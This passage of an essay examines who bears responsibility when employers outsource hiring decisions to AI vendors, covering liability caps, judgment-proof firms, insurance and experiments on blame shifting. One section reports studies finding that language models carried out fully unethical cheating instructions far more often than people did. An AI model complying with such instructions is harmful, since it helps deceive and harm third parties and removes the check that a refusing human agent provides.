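According to Hopkins and colleagues, a remedy must be possible, and the companies needed to carry it out must agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it. Their example is an imaginary hospital that uses software to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One company's program transcribes doctors' dictation into patient records, and another's uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis. An update makes the transcription less accurate for doctors with certain accents. The sepsis warnings get worse, and several hospitals drop the sepsis program, whose maker may not know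 that the transcription company exists.

If one company owned all the software, it could fix the problem more easily. But it would have little incentive to admit fault or pay compensation, and the hospital would find it hard to switch to another company. If separate companies competed, the hospital could replace the sepsis program, but the new one might depend on the same faulty transcripts. An independent company that runs the patient records might notice the problem first, because it deals with all the others, but it could not fix their models.

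The hospital example is hypothetical, so it cannot show which of these outcomes is most common. It does suggest that neither a shorter chain nor a more competitive market would guarantee a remedy. An employer, for instance, might replace its applicant-ranking software after complaints and unknowingly buy another product built on the same model.

### Who writes the rule

In fissured work, the lead firm usually writes the standards, as a hotel brand does for its franchisees. But when a firm buys an AI system, the vendor often writes the decision rule and the firm can only configure it. For example, many of pymetrics's clients were large companies, but their main contribution to the model was a list of employees.

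The provider often has the bargaining power also. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a major AI provider has many customers and depends little on any one of them, while a customer may depend on the provider for an essential part of its business. The provider can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it terms and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. It also runs the software on its own computers, so it keeps control of the product after the sale. A cleaning contractor rarely has such power over a hotel chain. The customer may also have to apply a rule that the provider will not show it, whereas a franchisee can read the brand manual it has to follow.

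Remedies borrowed from fissured work are difficult to apply to AI hiring because they tend to target a powerful firm that both benefits from the work and controls the business doing it. In AI hiring, the employer benefits from the decision but may have little control over the rule used to make it, while the vendor controls the rule but isn't hiring anyone. One rejected applicant has sued a vendor directly, in *Mobley v. Workday*.

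The reversal is only partial, because the employer still decides whether to buy the tool, what the job requires, and whether a person reads the résumés that score badly. Reading those résumés carefully might help the applicant more than any change to the model. Leaving the vendor's default cut-off in place is also the employer's choice, because it could have changed the setting.

In Barcelona, the agency's analysts kept even more control. They chose the keywords and wrote the shortlists, and the platform let them filter candidates by age and sex. Hopkins and colleagues note that large customers may also be able to influence the product. How much control has moved to the vendor therefore depends on the product and the customer, and a court would have to examine both.

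### The case that software is easier to trace

An AI-mediated decision divided among several companies may still be easier to trace than one made by people. A manager who rejects a résumé may leave no record of the reason, and might have decided differently the next day. Barcelona Activa could not see TalentClue's rules, but TalentClue could in principle disclose them. Barcelona Activa also had no record of its own analysts' reasons, and the analysts probably could not reconstruct them for thousands of old decisions.

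Software can keep such records automatically. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging which version of the system was active for each decision, the settings and cut-off, the vendor's updates, and any manual override. With that log and the old version of the software, an investigator could repeat the decision under identical conditions, which is impossible with a recruiter's decision. The investigator could then change a single detail of the applicant's résumé, such as her graduation date, and see whether the score changed.

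Bommasani and colleagues showed that this kind of replay is practical. They had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, which produced about 465,000 results, most of them for jobs the applicants had never sought. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, so no one in the sample was rejected by all of them.

The replay also depended on the vendor. pymetrics supplied the data and agreed that it could not edit or veto the research, which few vendors have done. The researchers sampled 1,000 applicants but could not get results for 61 of them because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years.

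Software can also apply one rule everywhere, so a fault affects everybody until someone finds it, and correcting it once corrects it for everybody. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would predict. Some employers shared the same model, so an applicant who failed at one would automatically fail at the other.

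Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection by one company did not make rejection by another more likely. The companies probably shared few screening vendors, and because they decided inconsistently, applicants had several separate chances.

Replaying a decision is harder with language models. A pymetrics model always gave the same score to the same game results, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a generative model's exact response cannot be reproduced, and that its explanation of an answer may be untrue. A log would still preserve the model's input and output. An investigator could also run the same résumé many times to see how much the score varies, but that would require the old version of the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn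 that vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not log their settings.

Companies also have a reason to keep poor records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence a regulator can use against it, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

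## How contracts, insurance and thin assets shift the cost of harm

How much a company spends on preventing harm depends partly on how much of that harm it expects to pay for. Outsourcing can lower the amount it expects to pay, because the people harmed may become less likely to win compensation from anyone, or because the company that owes them compensation may have too little money to pay. Contracts and insurance then determine which company bears the remaining cost.

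### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful he is. In general, a party weighs only the smaller of its assets and the harm it could cause.

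Shavell writes x for the cost of taking care, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of care, and H for the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral party whose assets, A, are less than H minimizes x + p(x)A instead. Each extra dollar of care saves the party less than it saves society, so the party spends too little on care. It may also take on activities that it should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

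The problem is worse under strict liability, where a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, than under negligence, where a careful party owes nothing. Suppose a $1,000 precaution would cut the risk of the $100,000 accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. It would be worth buying because it would prevent $3,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the expected loss of the person with $30,000 by only $900, so he would not buy it. Under negligence, he would expect to lose $1,500 if he skipped the precaution and would owe no damages if he took it, so he would spend the $1,000. Someone with less than $20,000 would skip it under either rule.

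A US Supreme Court decision let researchers test the theory. Under the Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that operated the site themselves. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in regions where the decision changed the law with plants in regions where courts already applied the narrower rule.

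Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 percent at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also cut back by 15 to 17 percent on production process changes that would have reduced pollution, while output and employment barely changed. The effect was strongest among the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts. But the parents already owned these subsidiaries, so the study does not show whether companies outsource dangerous work to escape liability.

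### Did hazardous work move to small firms?

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large companies hand hazardous tasks to small ones to avoid liability. When a workplace hazard causes disease decades later, the damages can be very large, and a small company may have closed before anyone sues. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small companies entered risky industries, and concluded that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20 percent, a figure quoted in Richard Brooks's *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002).

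The number of new small firms is indirect evidence, however, because it does not show that large firms gave them any work. Higher liability can also change prices and competition in ways that attract unrelated companies. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of US state laws on toxic pollution, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that spills influence which laws states adopt.

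Brooks describes an example closer to fissured work, from a study of the petrochemical industry. Large companies responded to rules on employer liability by outsourcing the safety training and supervision of some workers, even though the companies were often better placed to do both themselves.

### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limits on liability for spills and let states set their own liability rules. All 23 coastal states did so, and 20 put no limit on what a company could owe. Industry groups predicted that the big oil companies would stop carrying oil and leave it to small operators with old ships and few assets.

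Brooks found the opposite. In 1989 about twenty of the largest oil companies, the "majors," carried 28.8 percent of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States. Their share rose to 62.2 percent in 1990 and was 66.7 percent in 1996. In the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed, the majors' domestic shipments rose by 12 percent in 1990 and fell back the next year.

Brooks's explanation is that suppliers with few assets are also careless. In his model, a large firm can do risky work itself or hire a supplier that could pay only about half the damage from an accident. Hiring the supplier lets the two companies avoid some of the cost, but it also makes accidents more likely. Those extra accidents become expensive for the large firm if it may have to pay what the supplier cannot. With the numbers Brooks chose, outsourcing is worthwhile only if the large firm's chance of having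 to pay is below 70 percent. If the damage from an accident doubles, that threshold falls to about 57 percent.

The oil companies faced a real chance of having to pay for spills. Some states made the cargo's owner liable, and courts could hold a company responsible for a carrier it controlled. A spill could also damage an oil company's reputation even if another company owned the ship.

The timing is puzzling, though, because the act became law only in August 1990. Even if the majors had carried 28.8 percent of the oil until then and all of it afterward, their share for the whole year would have been only about 55 percent. Either the majors began carrying more of the oil before the act passed, or something other than the act explains part of the jump. Ownership also changed much later than shipping. The majors owned about 31 percent of the US-flagged tanker fleet in 1989 and 32 percent in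 1992. Their share reached 42 percent by 1996, but only because other owners' fleets shrank faster than theirs.

Other figures, published before Brooks's article, suggest the opposite. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found no major changes in the ownership or trading patterns of the fleet sailing between US ports. Among ships bringing oil from abroad, the oil companies' tonnage fell from 74.3 million to 66.4 million tons between 1990 and 1994, while independent owners' tonnage grew. Exxon gave up its own ships on these routes and apparently chartered others. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker ownership reflects fear of penalties* (1996) reported that major US oil companies' ownership of deep-sea tankers had fallen by almost 25 percent in two years.

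The sources conflict partly because Brooks measured domestic shipments by the company operating the ship, while the others measured imports or ownership. But importers also faced higher liability, and the majors' own fleets shrank in the import trade. Low charter rates gave the majors another reason to sell ships, and the National Research Council could not separate the effect of rates from that of liability. The evidence is enough to reject the prediction that higher liability always drives risky work toward companies with few assets, but too mixed to show that it reliably brings the work back in-house.

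Keeping the work in-house did not always put the parent company's money at risk either. Many oil companies moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon renamed its subsidiary Sea-River but denied doing so to avoid liability.

### An invented hiring example

Suppose an employer screens 10,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1 percent of them. Each of these 100 people loses $20,000, so the total harm is $2 million. The employer could spend $250,000 on human review of the borderline résumés, which would halve the errors and prevent $1 million of harm. These numbers, and those in the table, are made up.

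| Who bears the liability | Share of harm that applicants can claim | Cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Saving | Worth $250,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer deciding in-house | 30% | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Employer and vendor together | 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Vendor with $500,000 in assets | 30% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | No |
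| Vendor with $500,000 in assets | 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | No |

The employer that decides in-house buys the safeguard because it saves $300,000. If it splits the decision with a vendor, applicants may find it harder to prove what went wrong. If they then recover only 10 percent of their losses, the safeguard saves the two companies a combined $100,000. That is less than it costs, so neither company buys it, and bargaining with each other would not change that. The safeguard pays for itself only if applicants recover more than 25 percent of their losses.

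Lack of money does not cause that result. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish a "disappearing defendant," who is unlikely to be caught, from a judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. Splitting the decision produces a disappearing defendant, while the last two rows of the table show judgment-proof ones.

Suppose the vendor alone is liable, and its owners have $500,000 in the company and would pay for the safeguard with their own money. If applicants can claim 30 percent, the vendor owes $600,000 but can lose only $500,000. The safeguard would cut its loss to $300,000. That saves $200,000, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the owners don't buy it. If applicants can claim everything, the vendor owes $2 million without the safeguard and $1 million with it. It goes bankrupt either way, so the safeguard saves its owners nothing. Making it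 easier for applicants to win in court would not help unless someone else, such as an insurer or the employer, also had to pay.

The drop from 30 to 10 percent is an assumption, and no study cited here measures the effect. Splitting a decision could even raise recovery if the vendor keeps better records than the employer did.

### What AI contracts say

Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* finds that AI vendors often set contract terms that favor themselves. It draws on data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. According to State of AI, a website that reproduces TermScout's 2025 figures, 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81 percent of online software vendors in general. AI vendors are less likely to cap the customer's liability (38 percent, compared with 44 percent) or to promise that the product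 will match its documentation (17 percent, compared with 42 percent). Seventeen percent of AI vendors commit to full compliance with regulations.

The difference in caps is small, because most software vendors limit their liability anyway. The missing promises matter more for accountability, because an employer will find it hard to show a breach if the vendor never promised how the product would perform.

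Providers promise the general public even less. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of several generative AI services as they stood in November 2025. None described the quality of the service or gave any assurance about it. All disclaimed warranties and allowed the provider to change the service without notice. Business customers can try to negotiate better terms. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists audit rights and incident notification among the clauses becoming standard, but accuracy warranties and liability for AI "hallucinations" among those still in dispute.

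AI vendors often cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, according to Mondaq's *10 critical clauses for AI vendor contracts*. It describes a service company whose AI-written report contained an unsupported claim about regulatory compliance. The company's client incurred penalties, and because the AI vendor had limited its liability, the service company bore the whole loss.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs, can protect either the vendor or the customer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared the terms of AI coding tools. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform, and JetBrains requires them to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. OpenAI offers business customers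 an indemnity for the model's output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. That condition gives customers a stronger reason to use those features than an unconditional indemnity would.

A hiring vendor may also want the contract to say that the customer makes every employment decision. This resembles the clauses in staffing contracts that say the client is not an employer. The statement may be accurate where recruiters read every file, but it is inaccurate if the software rejects people before anyone sees their résumés. It is unclear how common these clauses are in contracts for hiring software.

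A cap on liability can leave a wealthy vendor with as little reason to prevent harm as a vendor with few assets. Suppose an employer pays $60,000 a year for screening software and owes rejected applicants $200,000 because of a fault in it. If the vendor has promised to cover such losses up to the fees paid, it pays $60,000 and the employer pays $140,000. Fixing half the errors would cut the total to $100,000, but the vendor would still pay $60,000, so it gains nothing from the repair unless applicants sue it directly or customers leave. National Law Review describes a compromise called a "supercap," which multiplies the ordinary cap for certain kinds of harm, such as harm to third parties. With a supercap of five times the fees, this vendor would pay the full $200,000 and would save $100,000 by fixing half the errors.

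### Why a contract does not bind the applicant

The contract between the employer and the vendor cannot take away the rejected applicant's claim against either of them, because she never signed it. If she wins $20,000 from the employer, the employer must pay her, even if the vendor has promised to cover the loss. The employer can then try to recover the money from the vendor, but it bears the loss if the vendor is bankrupt or has already reached its liability cap. The same applies in reverse if she sues the vendor and the employer has indemnified it.

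IPO's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) deals separately with liability between the parties, liability to third parties and liability under statutes. Regulators don't have to accept a contract's labels. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that a company cannot use a contract to escape a role that the Act gives it based on the facts.

An indemnity can still affect the applicant indirectly. A wealthy vendor's promise may let a small employer pay a judgment it could not otherwise afford. It can also put the cost on the company best able to fix the fault. Business Law Today (2024) defends vendor indemnities on similar grounds, because the customer usually controls only how it uses the system and what data it enters. But a fully indemnified employer has less reason to check the tool before relying on it.

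Courts may soon test these promises. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the lawsuit against a hiring software vendor, the judge ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, SGR Law expects the case to increase the risk of indemnity disputes and of claims against employers.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can pay victims when a company cannot, but companies with few assets have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have paid anyway, so he may sensibly decide not to insure.

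Lawmakers can require companies to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either rule can improve safety, but may also keep out small companies whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance works best if insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, insurance can make the company less careful, because its insurer pays for its mistakes.

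In oil shipping, for example, the Oil Pollution Act required shipowners to prove that they had enough wealth or insurance to cover the maximum federal liability. Most relied on mutual insurance clubs, which set premiums partly by a ship's age and type and its owner's reputation. The clubs threatened to stop insuring ships on American routes, but Brooks reports that the vast majority of tanker companies stayed in the market and met the requirement. The government phased in the requirement over several years, which gave insurers and owners time to adjust.

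Insurers may find it harder to assess a hiring model than a physical asset such as a ship. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* reports that professional liability insurers are filing AI exclusions that make cover depend on documented governance and on disclosing AI use to clients. These conditions could encourage care if the documents reflect real testing. An outright exclusion would be worse for a job applicant harmed by the model, because she could collect only from the company's own assets.

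The effect of an exclusion also depends on the type of policy. Professional liability insurance covers errors in the services a company sells, so an exclusion in that policy would mainly affect the vendor. Employers usually insure against discrimination claims under a separate employment practices policy, which might still cover them.

### When the vendor is richer than its customers

AI vendors are often unlike thinly funded subcontractors. A cleaning contractor usually has far less money than the hotel that hires it, but many AI vendors are larger than most of their customers. More than 11,000 employers use Workday, according to the law firm KMK Law, and many of them are probably smaller than Workday. If a vendor like this takes too little care, the liability caps and disclaimers in its contracts are a more likely reason than a lack of assets.

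A large vendor may have a stronger incentive to prevent harm than any of its customers. Suppose 20 employers like the one in the invented example use the same model, and one $250,000 safeguard would halve errors for all of them. If applicants recover only 10 percent of their losses, the safeguard would save each employer $100,000, so no employer would buy it alone. A wealthy vendor that had to pay all the claims would save $2 million, so it would buy the safeguard. A vendor with only $500,000 would owe $4 million without the safeguard and $2 million with it, so it would go bankrupt either way.

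Employers that expect to pay for a vendor's mistakes have a reason to avoid vendors that could not reimburse them. Brooks argues that oil companies had a similar reason to avoid shippers with few assets. KMK Law warns that using an outside platform does not necessarily protect an employer from discrimination claims. An employer that believes only the vendor is liable for the software has much less reason to check the vendor's finances.

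## Who people blame when a contractor or a machine decides

A company that expects to pay no damages may still take care if it expects people to blame it, because customers can leave, employees can quit, and people who feel wronged can complain to a regulator. Handing a decision to an intermediary could weaken this pressure in two ways. People might blame the intermediary instead, so that somebody still has a reason to be careful, or they might blame everyone less, so that nobody has much reason to be careful.

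Experiments can distinguish these outcomes. Many are laboratory games played for small sums, in which researchers measure blame by letting one player reduce another's earnings. In others, participants judge an invented company.

### Hiring someone else to be selfish

In a "dictator game," one player decides how to split money with another, who has no say. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which players repeatedly either made the split themselves or hired an agent to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Players who wanted to keep more could look for an agent who shared less, without choosing a selfish split themselves.

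One explanation is that the player who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. Similarly, a hotel that hires the cheapest cleaning contractor never has to decide to underpay a cleaner. But these experiments measured what recipients received, not whom they blamed.

In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) studied how onlookers react when someone can hand a decision to an intermediary. The first player could split $10 with a receiver who had nothing, or sell the right to make the split to an intermediary, who started with $5. A fourth player could then take money from the first. The 64 participants took each role in turn, and as punishers they set a penalty for each of 27 possible outcomes.

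First players who kept the whole $10 lost an average of $5.22 to punishment. Those who sold the game for $10 lost $4.30, about 18 percent less, although the receiver still got nothing and the intermediary had no choice. First players who sold for $5 lost $1.27 when the intermediary kept the other $5, which also left the receiver with nothing. The punishers seem to have responded mainly to how much the first player took and how directly, and much less to how the receiver fared.

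Only the first player could lose money in this game, so punishers who blamed the intermediary could not punish the intermediary. The effect also depended on the setup, since using a third party did not significantly reduce punishment in a variant built around taking money instead of selling the right to share it. In a separate study, Coffman found that intermediaries also reduced the rewards for charitable giving.

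### Blame that moves and blame that disappears

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could give everyone five points, or keep nine, give nine to a second player and leave one for each of the two receivers. The dictator could also let the second player choose between these splits. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players, choosing whom to punish.

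In another version, the dictator could let a computerized die choose, with a 40 percent chance of an unfair split. The main version had 144 participants and the die version had 132. The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | From the dictator | From the second player | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version: dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
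| Main version: second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Die version: dictator chose it | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die version: the die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

When a person made the unfair choice, the total punishment barely changed, but most of it moved from the dictator to that person. When a die roll determined the outcome, the dictator still took most of the punishment, and the total fell by about a quarter. The totals are sums of the two averages, and Bartling and Fischbacher did not test them separately.

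Receivers also judged the decision to use the die by its result. The dictator lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split but only 0.56 when it produced the fair one. If people judge companies the same way, a firm that buys an untested screening tool will attract little blame until the tool visibly harms someone.

Avoiding punishment was a strong reason to delegate. Only 17 percent of dictators handed the choice to the second player when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 percent when receivers could. Dictators who delegated could also expect to end up with more points, 5.93 compared with fewer than five for those who chose for themselves, whichever split they picked.

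When 96 people played ten rounds, receivers continued to punish mainly the second player. But the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose receivers expect a 40 percent chance of an unfair split before anyone acts. The dictator delegates to someone known to be selfish, which raises the chance to 55 percent, and that person's choice then raises it to 100 percent. The dictator added 15 of the 60 percentage points and so bears a quarter of the responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. It implies that a company should attract more blame for choosing a contractor with a known record of wage violations than one with a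 clean record.

People did not always draw such distinctions, though. In a version where dictators could be selfish only by delegating, the second player still received most of the punishment, and the dictator's share did not rise significantly. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* tested a case in which delegating made a fair outcome impossible. Dictators still escaped some punishment, and the intermediary, who could not have prevented the unfair outcome, received more.

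Some businesses advertise that they can take the blame for a client's decisions. The McShane Group, a consultancy that supplies temporary executives to troubled companies, told clients that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so the permanent leader would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor."

Using a go-between can also increase blame. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott studied dictators' decisions that were announced either by the dictator or by a spokesperson. When there was room to shift the blame, receivers punished both the dictator and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A company that makes a decision itself but sends someone else to announce it may therefore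 be blamed more than if it had made the announcement.

### When an algorithm discriminates

Nobody can punish an algorithm, just as nobody can punish the die, but people chose the algorithm's data, goal and cut-off. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react when an algorithm treats applicants unfairly. In one study, 770 Americans read about a software company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave them lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 when the algorithm gave the ratings and 73 when the specialist did.

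The main reason appears to be that participants were less likely to think the algorithm disliked women or did not want to hire them. This difference in perceived motive statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The result also appeared for race and age discrimination, and in a broadly representative British sample of about 1,500 people, though the effect there was small. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest gap in outrage.

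Outrage at an act differs from outrage at the company responsible for it. In another study, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Algorithm screened applicants | Person screened applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After learning of the discrimination | 64.5 | 60.2 |

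In this study, outrage rose less when an algorithm had discriminated, but it started higher because many people already disliked the use of algorithms in hiring. Using the algorithm did not protect the company, which ended up facing slightly more outrage, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Using an algorithm protected a company slightly from blame in a study that described two companies side by side. Participants rated how much blame and punishment each company deserved and how angry they were with it. The company whose algorithm discriminated scored 54, compared with 60 for the one whose employee did. When the two companies instead hired unusually many women, the one with the algorithm got less praise, 42 compared with 51. A company that automates to avoid blame may therefore also get less credit when things go well.

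Other results concern consequences that a company is more likely to fear in practice. The Norwegian employees were no less likely to want a public apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women when an algorithm was at fault. But in the last of the eight studies, people were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

People's outrage at a discriminatory algorithm also depended on who made it. In a study of 783 people from the United States and Canada, outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.85 when a human discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. It rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known as hostile to women, and fell to 4.96 when it came from a company that was run by women and had equal pay. The discrimination against applicants was the same in each case. An employer might therefore attract less criticism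 by buying from a vendor with a good reputation, even if the product is no fairer. However, the study measured outrage at the discrimination and did not ask how participants would divide blame between the employer and the vendor.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports a conflicting result. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants, people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. The conflict suggests that the difference in perceived motive is not fixed and may depend on how researchers describe the case.

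### Delegating to a machine for someone else

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money at a German university. Each of 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers to determine another participant's bonus or to delegate the task. Of these, 76 could delegate to another participant and 73 to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros, depending on who had done the puzzles and whether the answer was right.

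Even after a wrong answer, people on average added money. In the algorithm group, they gave about €0.85 to a decision-maker who had relied on his or her own wrong answer and €1.30 to one who had relied on the algorithm's. In the human group, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. People gave similar rewards for correct answers whether or not the decision-maker had delegated.

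Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, but the evidence is weak. The effect of delegating to an algorithm was barely statistically significant. The effect of delegating to a person was not significant, but that does not show that the two effects differ. Bartling and Fischbacher, by contrast, found that delegating to a person greatly reduced punishment. One likely reason is that the second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game chose to be unfair, whereas a person who gets a puzzle wrong has made an honest mistake.

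Participants delegated to the machine in 56 percent of cases and to a person in 46 percent. The difference was not significant, so they did not exploit whatever advantage the machine gave them. People who thought they had made more mistakes themselves were more likely to delegate. This fits the usual defense of outsourcing, that people hand over tasks they expect someone else to do better.

### Asking a machine to cheat without saying so

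Delegation may also change how the person who delegates behaves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the press release reposted by Disabled World, *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025).

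People cheated less when they had to write explicit rules for the machine. When they only had to set a general goal, over 80 percent cheated, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports a similar increase in cheating when people taught the machine through examples. It made no difference whether people chose to delegate or had to.

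Employers can give hiring software this kind of indirect instruction, as pymetrics's clients did by picking employees for it to learn from. An employer that wants young applicants could ask for people who resemble its best salespeople without mentioning age, and might not admit the preference even to itself. A lead firm does something similar when it offers a contractor a price that leaves too little to pay overtime. But the experiments involved deliberate cheating, so they cannot show how often employers use goals or examples this way.

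A human agent may refuse a dishonest instruction. Köbis and colleagues found machines far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The language models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may comply at different rates.

In fissured work, a contractor's employees may object to an order or report it, and they can later testify about it. Using software that simply complies removes that check, and this accountability is lost no matter how people assign blame afterward.

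### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the companies behind it, much as the front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

Blame can fall on a bystander partly because people want to punish someone and cannot punish a machine. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap." Feier and colleagues give an example from Arizona, where a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. People there later attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection to her death.

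A recruiter who approves nearly everything the software recommends could easily become a crumple zone. Suppose the employer that rejected the woman's résumé overnight now requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. The software sends him 600 in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. He sees each applicant's score and résumé but not the software's reasons, and he overrules it about three times a day. A year later, a journalist finds that the company has been rejecting qualified applicants over fifty, and the recruiter's name is on every rejection.

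The reviewer could have stopped any one of the rejections, so he looks responsible for all of them. But he probably could not have noticed the discrimination, because each rejection looked defensible by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of applicants. The vendor, which wrote the scoring rules, and the employer, which set the cut-off and his workload, were in a much better position to find it.

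A doctor who signs an insurer's denials on a program's recommendation may be in the same position. The insurer decides how many claims she must review in an hour and whether she sees the patient's full record. If a patient goes without treatment, the doctor's signature makes the denial look like a medical judgment, even if she had no time to make one.

Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest why a company might benefit from having a recruiter approve its software's rejections, whatever that approval does to its legal position. In their experiment, dictators who delegated a choice kept much more of the blame when a die decided than when another person did. If the same holds for companies, an employer that lets software reject applicants automatically will keep much of the blame, and it could shed more by adding a person who appears to make the decision. The person in the experiment had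 a real choice, unlike a hurried recruiter, but the study of powerless intermediaries suggests that people may blame the recruiter anyway.

Other research makes the prediction less certain. Feier and colleagues cite findings that people who monitor AI receive less blame for wrongdoing than people who work without it. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) examined decision-makers who received advice before choosing how to treat someone else. Participants considered decision-makers who followed selfish advice more responsible if the advice came from an AI than if it came from a person, but punished them equally. A recruiter who follows software might therefore seem more responsible than one who follows a colleague, but not be punished more.

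The same study suggests why reviewers might approve almost everything. Selfish decision-makers who had followed selfish advice were punished less than those who had received no advice, while those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished more. A recruiter who expects similar treatment will feel safer making a mistake the software recommended than one that went against its recommendation.

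A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be checking carefully, since the recommendations may be good. An employer could test this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. None of the experiments described here varied reviewers' time, information or authority, so they cannot show how much blame depends on the control a reviewer actually has.

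### Courts, regulators and customers

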